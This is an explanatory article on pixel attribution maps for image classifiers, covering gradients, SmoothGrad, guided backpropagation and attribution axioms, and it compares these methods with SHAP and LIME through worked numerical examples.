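# Pixel attribution for image classifiers and how it differs from SHAP and LIME

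## What a pixel attribution map shows

Pixel attribution is a way to explain a single decision of an image classifier, a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". Each pixel gets a relevance score, a number that represents its part in the decision. Colouring the picture by these scores produces a pixel attribution map. People who build or audit classifiers use these maps to look for faults that accuracy figures don't show, such as a network telling wolves from dogs by the snow around them.

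### Images, classifiers and gradients

A computer stores a picture as a grid of pixels. In a greyscale picture, each pixel is one number for brightness, usually from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour pixel needs three numbers, which slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe as intensities of red, green and blue. The grid of red values is the red channel, and green and blue have their own channels. A colour photograph 800 pixels wide and 600 high is therefore a list of 1.44 million numbers. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, contrasts pixels, which mean little individually, with inputs such as age or heart rate.

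A classifier turns this list into one number for each class it knows, the class score. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a lecture from a Stanford course, use a toy picture of four greyscale pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The classes are cat, dog and ship, and each has four weights and a constant. For "dog" the sum is

1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9

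The cat score is −96.8 and the ship score lies in between, so the predicted class is dog. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become probabilities of about 0.13, 0.87 and 0.001. Attribution methods usually start from the class score, because a class's probability can rise just because the other scores fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the score for that reason when they generated pictures typical of a class.

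Practical classifiers are neural networks, which chain many such weighted sums in layers with a simple non-linear step between them. Training sets the weights. The network that Simonyan and colleagues studied was trained on 1.2 million labelled images in 1,000 classes.

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. The sums from all positions form a new grid, called an activation map. In a later lecture of the Stanford course, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) apply six 5 by 5 filters to a colour image 32 pixels on a side. This gives six 28 by 28 activation maps, because a 5-pixel window fits at 28 positions along a 32-pixel side. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, so numbers deep in the network summarise large areas of the picture.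 The last layers combine these numbers into class scores.

The vision transformer described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) divides an image into square patches and treats each patch as a language model treats a word. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for its position. Layers of self-attention then update each patch's numbers using information from all the patches. An extra entry, the classification token, passes through the same layers, and its final state determines the class scores. Convolutional layers are built to combine information from neighbouring positions, whereas a vision transformer must learn most spatial relations from its training data.

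In both kinds of network, a class score has a gradient, which lists the rate at which the score changes as each input value changes slightly. In the four-pixel example, the gradient of the dog score is its weights: 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0. Brightening the third pixel by one unit raises the score by 2.1, whatever the other pixels are. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image and describes only the effect of small changes to that image. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network.

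### Feature attribution, and its image case

Feature attribution explains a prediction by giving each feature, or input, a number for its contribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe this as distributing credit or blame among the inputs. The explanation is local because it concerns one case, whereas a global explanation would describe the logic of the whole model.

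Features depend on the type of data. In a table, each column is a feature. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, gives the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. In a sentence, each word is a feature. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) uses the example "the movie is not that bad", where each word gets a score for its effect on whether the sentence is classified as positive or negative.

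Ribeiro and colleagues explained a network's predictions for a photograph that included an acoustic guitar. The three most probable classes were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). They made a separate explanation for each class. The one for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the network's mistake was understandable.

An explanation can also show that a network is right for a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 pictures in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Part of the change may have come from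 the students taking a second look.

Attribution is a narrow kind of explanation. The survey by Bodria and colleagues also covers counterfactuals, which are inputs similar to the original that receive a different label, and prototypes, which are typical examples of a class. Attribution scores also do not establish causes in the world. Sarpong and Commey point out that a causal reading needs assumptions about how the data arose, and that people who use these methods rarely state those assumptions.

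In *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar defines pixel attribution as feature attribution with pixels as the features. The output is a map that is the same size as the image or can be projected onto it. Each map is for one class, so the same photograph gets different maps for "Labrador" and "electric guitar".

### Two senses of "saliency map"

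The names for these methods are inconsistent. Molnar lists sensitivity map, saliency map, pixel attribution map, gradient-based attribution, feature relevance, feature attribution and feature contribution as names for the same family of methods. Bau writes "salience map" and "sensitivity analysis", and Simonyan and colleagues use "image-specific class saliency map". Some of these names are too broad, such as "feature attribution", which also covers tables and text. "Gradient-based" is too narrow because several of the methods never compute a gradient.

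The term "saliency map" causes the most confusion because it already had another meaning. In vision research, it is a map of how conspicuous each location in a scene is. Itti and Koch (2001), in *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention*, trace it to Koch and Ullman's 1985 model, in which attention visits locations in order of decreasing saliency. Itti and Koch give the example of a red dinner jacket among black tuxedos, which draws the eye whatever the viewer is doing. Researchers test such models against recordings of eye movements.

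That kind of map uses contrasts of colour, brightness and orientation within the picture to predict where people will look, so it needs no classifier and no class. A pixel attribution map depends on a particular network, so a different network may produce a different map of the same photograph. If a classifier identified the guests at that dinner by their shoes, a good attribution map would mark the shoes and not the jacket.

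### Where SHAP and LIME belong

SHAP and LIME are feature attribution methods, though they are often presented as alternatives to feature attribution. SHAP bases its scores on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. LIME fits a simple model to how the output changes when parts of the input are removed. Both work on tables, text and images.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, defined a class of "additive feature attribution methods", in which a base value plus the scores of the features present approximates the model's output. The class includes LIME, three earlier ways of estimating Shapley values, and two methods designed for neural networks, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, both of which produce pixel attribution maps. LIME is therefore more closely related to some pixel attribution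 methods than the usual labels suggest. The paper does not list the plain gradient, whose entries in the four-pixel example add up to 4.9, far from 437.9.

SHAP and LIME are often used on images too. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, ran LIME and two versions of SHAP on ordinary photographs and on microscope slides of more than a billion pixels. The useful comparison is therefore between particular methods, which differ in what they score, what access to the model they need and what their numbers mean.

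LIME scores superpixels, patches of adjoining pixels of similar colour, to keep its explanations legible. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that nobody can make sense of a prediction from thousands of separate weights. The main obstacle to scoring single pixels with SHAP is the computation required. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) rates SHAP as workable for tables and image regions but too computationally demanding for single pixels. That judgement fits Kernel SHAP, which queries the model repeatedly, but not every version of SHAP. In the experiments in *Feature salience* (2026), Gradient SHAP gave each colour value of an image its own score, three to a pixel.

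Someone who can reach a classifier only through a website can send it altered pictures and record the answers, but cannot compute a gradient. LIME and Kernel SHAP need only those answers, so they are model-agnostic. Danese and colleagues note that gradient methods are not, because they require the model's internal state. Gradient methods do take less computation than covering every location of a picture in turn, which Bau notes takes hundreds of runs of the network, while a gradient method needs one backward pass or a few. Gradient SHAP is a gradient method, so a reader cannot tell from the name "SHAP" alone what access a method had.

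All the maps look alike, so it is easy to overlook what their values measure. In the dog example, the third pixel matters most by the gradient, at 2.1 per unit of brightness. An all-black picture has a dog score of 3.2, which is the constant alone. The difference between the two pictures' scores is 434.7, of which the second pixel accounts for 300.3 and the third for 50.4. Both rankings are valid. The gradient measures the effect of a small change to a pixel, while the comparison measures the pixel's share of the difference in score from a reference image, the picture that stands for "no information". A different reference image would give different shares. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every feature attribution method makes assumptions, and they ask researchers to report those assumptions with the map.

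### Three photographs, three methods

Molnar shows how much maps can differ even when every method uses gradients. The classifier is VGG-16, a convolutional network with 1,000 classes. It classifies a photograph of a dog beside a copy of the textbook as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%, a bowl of ramen as "soup bowl" (50%), and an octopus on the sea floor as "eel" (70%). Molnar maps the most probable class for each picture with three methods. Vanilla Gradient displays the gradient itself, SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the picture, and Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, so its map shows coarse regions.

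On the dog photograph, Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad both highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. On the ramen, the Vanilla Gradient map shows little more than blurry specks. SmoothGrad highlights the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, and Grad-CAM highlights the egg and the upper part of the bowl. On the octopus, Vanilla Gradient fails again, SmoothGrad highlights mostly the animal, and the Grad-CAM map is too messy to read.

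Whether a map highlights the object is an unreliable measure of its accuracy, though SmoothGrad does best by it. The octopus map is for "eel", a wrong answer, yet it still highlights the animal. In the book image, Grad-CAM's map for "greyhound" misses the dog, either because Grad-CAM misplaced the evidence or because the network really used that part of the picture. Judging three photographs by eye cannot settle which maps are accurate, and more photographs would not help much, because nobody has an independent record of which pixels VGG-16 relied on. For the ramen, Molnar offers two explanations, eggs plus chopsticks or the shape of the bowl plus some ingredients, and has no way to choose between them.

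## From an image and a class to one score per pixel

Two people can explain the same prediction of the same network and get different maps, because "a map for greyhound" leaves several choices open. The usual notation hides most of them. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a network S that turns an image x = (x_1, ..., x_p) into C class scores, S_1(x) to S_C(x). An attribution method takes S, x and a class c, and returns

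R^c = (R_1^c, ..., R_p^c)

where R_i^c is the relevance score of input i for class c. A plain p is the number of inputs, while p_c, further on, is the probability of class c.

Many networks take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each image has 50,176 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 150,528 inputs. With 1,000 classes, there are 1,000 possible maps of the image, containing about 150 million scores in total if each input gets a score. Photographs are rarely this size. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, resize each picture to 256 pixels, cut out the central 224 by 224 square and rescale the colour values. Anything outside the square gets no score because it never reaches the network.

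*Back to the Baseline* (2025) defines an attribution method as any function that takes an input and a model and returns a score for each input dimension. The definition does not specify what the scores measure, so a program that returned random numbers would qualify.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Ancona and colleagues give an example with money. A formula predicts an investor's capital after ten years from two investments:

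capital = 1.05 × (first investment) + 10 × (second investment)

An extra dollar adds $1.05 in the first investment and $10 in the second, so the next dollar should go into the second. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first produces $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000.

The numbers 1.05 and 10 are sensitivities, which measure the effect of a small change. The dollar amounts are contributions, or shares of the output. Ancona and colleagues call these two kinds of attribution "local" and "global", which is confusing because both explain a single prediction.

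In a nonlinear network, an input's gradient can differ completely from its contribution to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a network with one input. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero because a small change in the input doesn't change the output, even though the input accounts for the output's whole rise from 0 to 1.

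Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out the contribution version of the problem for images. Their classifier has one output, f(x), which is positive when the object is present and negative when it is absent. They look for pixel scores that satisfy

f(x) ≈ R_1 + R_2 + ... + R_p

A positive score is evidence that the object is present, and a negative score is evidence against it. They call this a pixel-wise decomposition.

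Bach and colleagues reject the gradient for this purpose for two reasons. First, a function's slope at a point has no direct relationship to its value there. Second, they want to explain how the prediction differs from a state of maximal uncertainty, f(x) = 0, but the gradient may not point towards the nearest image where the classifier is undecided, and may instead point towards a local peak where the classifier's answer is still the same.

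A contribution therefore needs something to compare the image with. Sundararajan and colleagues include a reference image, x', in their definition of attribution. They argue that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. For object recognition they use a black image, on which the prediction is close to zero. A plain gradient needs no reference image, because it describes only the effect of small changes to the image itself. Choosing x' is a separate problem, which arises again wherever a method removes pixels.

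Ancona and colleagues recommend contributions for explanation and sensitivities for finding out how to change an input, for example to build an adversarial image, which is altered slightly to flip its label. That seems a sensible default, but an engineer who worries that camera noise could flip a label would need sensitivities rather than contributions.

### Which class to explain

Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, shows why the class matters with a handwritten 3 that a network labels as 2, despite being more than 99% accurate on such digits. The maps for "2" mark the top and left strokes as strong evidence for a 2, while the maps for "3" mark the left stroke as evidence against a 3. Alber suggests that the network may give too little weight to whether lines are continuous, or that the training data may contain too few 3s with such a stroke. He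 calls these explanations presumptions, which hold only if the maps are meaningful.

A map for the predicted class alone would have missed the evidence against "3". Most researchers still make one map per image, but they choose different classes to explain. Simonyan and colleagues explain the class with the highest score. Ancona and colleagues say that the usual target is the correct class. Murphy and Shrestha explain the correct class if the network gives it a probability above 0.05, and otherwise the predicted class. Under that rule, a misclassified photograph can get a map for a class to which the network gave a probability of 0.06.

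The same issue arises with correct predictions when a picture contains several things. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses a photograph of an ice-cream sundae with chocolate topping. A vision transformer gives it probabilities of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". The paper's method searches for the smallest set of pixels that is enough for the network to recognise a class. In two runs that differed only in the class, it picked out visibly different parts of the dessert.

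Another option is to explain the difference between two class scores, S_c − S_d, where d is a rival class. This suits a question such as "why a husky and not a wolf?" If fur raises both scores equally, it cancels out, leaving what separates the two animals. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) makes such a map for two-class problems by subtracting the map for the wrong class from the map for the right one. With more classes, *DiffGradCAM* (2025) subtracts a summary of all the rival scores. The summary can be their mean, which represents a typical rival, or the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, which gives the strongest rival the most weight.

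### Class score or probability

The output to explain can be the class score or the probability that softmax computes from it. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, allows S_c to stand for either. The difference is easiest to see in the gradients. Softmax gives

p_c = e^(S_c) / Σ_k e^(S_k)

where the sum runs over all classes k. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

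log p_c = S_c − log Σ_k e^(S_k)

Now take the gradient of each side, written ∇. On the left, ∇ log p_c is ∇p_c divided by p_c. On the right, the gradient of the last term is the average of all the classes' gradients, weighted by their probabilities. Multiplying through by p_c gives

∇p_c = p_c (∇S_c − Σ_k p_k ∇S_k)

*Grad-CAM++* (2017) states the gradient in this form, and Lerma and Lucas derive an equivalent form in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023).

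Suppose there are only two classes, c and d. Then p_d = 1 − p_c, and the formula reduces to

∇p_c = p_c (1 − p_c) (∇S_c − ∇S_d)

If the network assigns class c a probability of 98%, the gradient of the probability is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 times the difference between the two score gradients. At a probability of 50%, this factor would be 0.25, nearly 13 times as large. The gradient therefore weakens as the probability approaches 100%, an effect known as saturation.

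Saturation is the usual reason for choosing the class score, and it is the reason *GAUGE* (2026) gives. Using the logarithm of the probability does not solve the problem, because its gradient has the factor 1 − p_c, which is 0.02 in the example, compared with 0.0196 for the probability itself.

Saturation usually has little effect on how a single gradient map looks, though. It scales every pixel by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged, and software usually rescales a map before displaying it. Lerma and Lucas tried Grad-CAM with both the probability and its logarithm and could barely see a difference, as expected from the formula. The factor does matter when a method adds up gradients from several images, because images that the model classifies confidently then count for less.

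The bracket in the formula has a larger effect because it brings in the other classes. Lerma and Lucas consider an input that raises every class score at the same rate. It doesn't change any probability, so its probability gradient is zero, but its class-score gradient can be any size. They also show that two networks can give identical probabilities and still have very different class-score maps, because adding the same quantity to all the scores cancels out in the softmax, even if that quantity varies from image to image. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes the same problem in class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM.

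*Saliency Maps* interprets a positive gradient to mean that increasing a pixel's colour values would raise the predicted probability. For a map of the class score, this is true only if the pixel's gradient for class c exceeds the weighted average in the bracket. For example, increasing a pixel's colour values can raise the score for "husky" but lower the probability of "husky" if it raises the score for "wolf" by more.

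Lerma and Lucas conclude that probabilities are generally the better choice, except for methods prone to saturation, such as Grad-CAM. However, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes class-score gradients as more common, although it uses the logarithm of the probability to match its theory of training. Simonyan and colleagues tried probabilities when generating typical pictures of a class and found the results less distinct.

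Contrasting the class score with its rivals avoids both difficulties. Subtracting the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the rival scores from the class score, as *DiffGradCAM* can do, gives log(p_c / (1 − p_c)), the log-odds of the class. The gradient of the log-odds is the probability gradient without the factor p_c (1 − p_c), so it does not fade as confidence grows. The log-odds also stay the same when the same quantity is added to every class score. They are a better target than the class score alone for explaining why one label beat the others. The class score is still the natural choice for explaining what in the picture counts towards "husky" at all.

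### Three colour channels, one pixel

A method that scores every input returns three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Drawing a map requires combining them into one. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value. Murphy and Shrestha add the signed values. *GAUGE* adds the absolute values, so that positive and negative values don't cancel out. *There and Back Again* (2020), which treats the same step for channels inside a network, also uses the norm, the square root of the sum of squares.

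These rules can rank pixels differently. Here are two pixels with invented gradients:

| Pixel | Red, green, blue | Sum | Absolute sum | Largest magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, −0.5, 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Pixel B ranks first under the sum, and pixel A ranks first under the other two rules. The sum is the effect on the score of raising all three channels by one unit, which brightens the pixel. The absolute sum is the effect of moving each channel by one unit in whichever direction raises the score. The largest magnitude measures only the most influential channel. Any of these may be of interest in a map of sensitivities, but only the sum preserves the total in a map of contributions.

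Taking absolute values too early can also do harm. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) reports that when Grad-CAM takes absolute values before combining channels, its maps outline prominent objects that are irrelevant to the predicted class. The effect is probably smaller when combining an image's three colour channels this way, because Grad-CAM combines far more channels, and they lie inside the network.

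### Whether to keep the sign

Once each pixel has a single score, a map can show either the signed score or its absolute value. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) includes both kinds of map, with different colours for positive and negative scores in the signed ones.

The meaning of a pixel score's sign depends on what the map measures. Suppose a network recognises a black letter on white paper. Darkening a stroke raises the class score, so the gradient there is negative, even though the stroke is evidence for the letter. The sign of a gradient shows whether brightening or darkening the pixel would raise the class score, and dropping it loses little if the aim is only to find influential pixels. In a map of contributions, a negative score means that the pixel counts against the class, so dropping the sign makes that pixel look like evidence for the class.

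Sundararajan and colleagues explain a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions get positive scores and their interiors negative ones, which suggests that the network relies on the boundary. Absolute values would have hidden this contrast by making the scores positive across the whole lesion. Ancona and colleagues confirm that negative scores can mark real evidence against a class. When they removed pixels with negative scores from an image of a digit, the class score went up. But on Inception V3, a larger network for photographs, the gradient-based methods they tested were poor at predicting the sign of a pixel's effect, so keeping the sign for that network also keeps a good deal of noise.

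The choice can also decide which method wins a comparison. Murphy and Shrestha rank pixels by their scores, remove and restore them in that order, and combine the results into one number, where higher is better. They compare their own method, Reveal-IG, with an older one, Blur-IG, on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Ranking by magnitude gives nearly equal results, 0.196 for Reveal-IG and 0.199 for Blur-IG. Using only positive scores gives Reveal-IG 0.234 and Blur-IG 0.085. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes absolute values of all its maps before testing them, so its results cannot show such differences. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) lists such processing, along with the choice of output, among the factors that make comparisons between methods unreliable.

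### Spreading a region's score over its pixels

LIME and several other methods score regions, so making a pixel map requires a rule for assigning each region's score to its pixels. Alber's code for LIME copies a superpixel's score to every pixel in it. Bach and colleagues divide a region's score equally among its pixels and, where regions overlap, add up each pixel's shares.

Suppose a region of 100 pixels has a score of 1 and another of 2,000 pixels has a score of 4. Copying each region's score to its pixels gives them 1 and 4, so the large region ranks higher. If each score is instead divided equally among the region's pixels, they get 0.01 and 0.002, and the small region ranks higher. Dividing also keeps the total at 5, whereas copying raises it to 8,100. Both rules rank pixels in the same order if all regions are the same size, as in a regular grid of patches, but superpixels vary in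 size.

Neither rule adds information about differences within a region. If a superpixel contains a dog's eye and some fur, the pixels in both get the same score, even if only one of them influenced the network. The superpixel's sharp outline comes from the program that divided the image, so it doesn't show that the explanation is precise.

### Properties of a good method

Sundararajan and colleagues found that when a map looks wrong, it is hard to tell from experiments whether the cause is the network, the altered images or the attribution method. They therefore start from properties that a method should have. Later sections use five of these properties.

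Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the class score of the image and that of the reference image:

R_1^c + ... + R_p^c = S_c(x) − S_c(x')

Completeness is also called "summation to delta" and, in game theory, "efficiency". Sundararajan and colleagues consider it most valuable when people use the model's output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium, and not just to pick a label.

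In the four-pixel dog example, with a black reference image, the shares are 84, 300.3, 50.4 and 0, which add up to the difference of 434.7. The decomposition of Bach and colleagues has no reference term, so it must also account for the constant of 3.2. For a linear classifier, they suggest dividing the constant equally among the pixels. Each pixel then gets an extra 0.8, which brings the total to the full dog score of 437.9. The fourth pixel gets a score of 0.8 even though its weight is zero.

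A correct total does not make the individual scores correct. Suppose two pixels add 6 and −4 to a class score, for a total of 2. Scores of 6 and −4 are complete, but so are 1.2 and 0.8, which divide the total in proportion to the magnitudes of 6 and −4 and make both pixels look like evidence for the class. Bach and colleagues use a rule like the second to show that the sum alone does not determine the individual scores. Sarpong and Commey note that some researchers also use completeness to test accuracy, although methods designed to be complete pass this test automatically.

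Even when a method satisfies completeness, the scores of a few pixels may not add up to the effect of removing them together. For example, a class score might be 1 if either of two pixels is white and 0 if both are black. In an image where both are white, removing one changes nothing, and removing both lowers the score by 1. Complete scores must add up to 1, so at least one pixel gets credit although removing it alone has no effect. Ancona and colleagues say a method satisfies "Sensitivity-n" if the scores of every group of n pixels add up to the effect of removing that group. Completeness is the case where n covers all the inputs. They prove that none of the five methods they compare can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per pixel cannot describe how pixels act together.

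Linearity requires that if one model's output is a times a second model's output plus b times a third's, its pixel scores are the same combination of their pixel scores. The map for a contrast, S_c − S_d, then equals the map for c minus the map for d. This holds only for signed maps, since subtracting absolute values gives a different map.

An input that never affects the output, whatever the image, should get a score of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call this "Sensitivity(b)". The extra 0.8 for the dog's fourth pixel breaks this rule. Their "Sensitivity(a)" requires that if the image and the reference image differ in only one input and their outputs differ, that input gets a nonzero score. Both properties are about contributions, despite their names. The gradient violates Sensitivity(a) in the one-input network described earlier.

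Two inputs are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the model's output, as when the model uses only their sum. Symmetry requires such inputs to get equal scores when their values are equal in the image and also equal in the reference image.

The last property, implementation invariance, requires that two networks get the same maps if they give the same output for every possible input, even if their weights differ. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network often has more weights than it needs to represent a function, so training can arrive at different weights for the same function depending on the starting values. These differences should not affect the explanation. Whether two networks count as the same depends on which output is compared. The networks that Lerma and Lucas describe have equal probabilities but different class scores, so they are the same only when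 probabilities are compared. Their class-score maps can differ even if the method satisfies implementation invariance for class scores.

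## Scores from the gradient of the class score

The gradient's main attraction is that it is fast to compute. It also satisfies implementation invariance, because two networks that give the same output for every image also respond identically to any small change to an image. Sarpong and Commey add that it gives zero to inputs that never affect the output but doesn't satisfy completeness.

### The plain gradient

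Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear classifier, such as the four-pixel one for cats, dogs and ships, whose weights show how much each pixel matters. A deep network has no such fixed weights. They therefore approximate it by a linear function that behaves almost identically for images close to x, the image to explain. This is a first-order Taylor approximation. For a slightly altered image z, it is

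S_c(z) ≈ S_c(x) + Σ_i R_i^c (z_i − x_i), with R_i^c = ∂S_c/∂x_i at x

The weights R_i^c of this linear function are the gradient, and they make up the map.

To compute the map, the software first runs the image through the network in a forward pass and stores the intermediate values. It then runs a backward pass, which starts with a signal of 1 at the chosen class and 0 at all the others and backpropagates it to the inputs. Finally, it merges each pixel's three colour values into one and draws the result. For their published maps, Simonyan and colleagues also averaged the maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions of each picture.

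A score of 0.5 means that raising the input by 0.01 raises the class score by about 0.005, if all other inputs stay the same. Inputs are measured in the units the network uses internally. *Does Explainability Transfer?* follows the usual practice of dividing red values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.229. One unit of red is then about 58 of the 255 brightness levels, and going from no red to full red takes more than four units. That is a large change, so the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of painting the pixel black. In a network built from piecewise linear steps, the gradient gives the exact effect of very small changes, but it fails once a change switches a neuron on or off.

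Simonyan and colleagues interpreted a large gradient as a sign that a small change to a pixel would change the class score a lot. They also assumed that such pixels would lie on the object. They tested this indirectly by using the maps to draw boxes around objects. Because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they also used a program that separates regions by colour. With five guesses per image, their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner of the same 2013 contest, whose training used object locations. Their result is respectable for a method trained on labels alone, but it is partly due to the colour program.

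### Going backwards through a ReLU

The non-linear step between layers is often a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Its derivative is one for positive inputs and zero for negative inputs, since a small change to a negative input doesn't affect the output. Backpropagation therefore passes the gradient through unchanged wherever the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass and sets it to zero everywhere else.

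Two other methods change only this rule. Zeiler and Fergus developed DeconvNet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to show which patterns in a picture excite a unit inside the network. It passes the backward signal wherever that signal is positive, whatever the ReLU's input was. Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet otherwise matches ordinary backpropagation. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). It passes the backward signal only where both the signal and the ReLU's input are positive.

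Here are the three rules applied to a 2 by 2 patch of ReLUs with invented values:

| Position | ReLU input | Arriving signal | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Top right | −1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | −4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the top right, DeconvNet passes on a signal of 0.9 through a unit that was off, so a small change there would have no effect on the class score. At the bottom left, the unit is on and raising its output would lower the class score. Only the plain gradient keeps that information. (The text of *Saliency Maps* describes DeconvNet as remembering which units were off in the forward pass. That is the plain gradient's rule, and the formula printed beside it is the correct one for DeconvNet.)

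Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that neither DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient. The scores from these methods therefore don't give the effect of a small change to a pixel. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) add in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that discarding negative signals can hide inputs that count against the class.

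Guided backpropagation remains popular because its maps have crisp outlines, but crispness is weak evidence of accuracy. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the guided maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are nearly identical. A map that barely changes with the class can't explain why the network chose one class over another. Guided backpropagation also fails a test, described in a later section, that scrambles the network's weights.

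### An important input with a gradient of zero

The one-input network in the previous section had a gradient of zero where its output had levelled off. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example with two inputs:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x_1 − x_2)

The output is 0 when both inputs are 0, rises with their sum until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1.

For y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the ReLU's input at x = (1, 1) is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The ReLU returns 0, so y is at its maximum of 1. The ReLU's gradient is also 0, so both inputs get a score of 0. At x = (0.3, 0.3), the ReLU's input is 0.4 and y is 0.6. The ReLU's gradient is now 1, and the minus signs before the ReLU and before each input contribute a factor of −1 each, so each input gets a score of −1 × 1 × −1 = 1.

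DeconvNet and guided backpropagation do no better, because both discard the −1 signal that reaches the ReLU and so return zero even at (0.3, 0.3). Removing one input at a time doesn't help at (1, 1) either, because the other input is enough to keep the output at 1. Something similar could happen in a photograph of a dog if either ear were enough for the network to recognise it. Integrated gradients, which the next section covers, deal with saturation by collecting gradients at many points between a reference image and the actual one.

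### Noisy maps and SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps of photographs tend to look like scattered specks. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) looked for the cause by tracking the gradient of a single pixel as they moved in small steps from a picture to a copy with noise too slight to see. The network classified every intermediate picture correctly, but the pixel's derivatives for red, green and blue fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

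These jumps are expected in a ReLU network because the slope changes abruptly whenever a unit switches on or off. Training rewards correct labels but does not reward smooth slopes. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) uses the established name for this problem, "shattered gradients". Smilkov and colleagues leave open the possibility that the map is right and the scattered pixels are central to the network's decision.

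A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and if they set the colour scale, the map may look almost black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile to prevent this.

Their remedy for the fluctuations, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image:

R_SG(x) = (1/n) Σ_j ∇S_c(x + g_j)

Each g_j is a fresh set of random values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues recommend setting σ to between 10% and 20% of the range of pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 255, that is about 25 to 51 levels, enough to make the image clearly grainy. They saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of n, so 50 samples reduce it to about a seventh of the error from one sample, and 100 samples reduce it only to a tenth.

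Sarpong and Commey explain that the average of the signed gradients estimates the gradient of a smoothed network, whose class score for an image is the original network's average score over noisy copies of it. This no longer holds if the software takes absolute values before averaging. If a pixel's gradient is 3 in one copy and −3 in another, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 3, so a pixel with no consistent effect can appear important. One form of LIME gives the same scores as signed SmoothGrad, as a later section shows.

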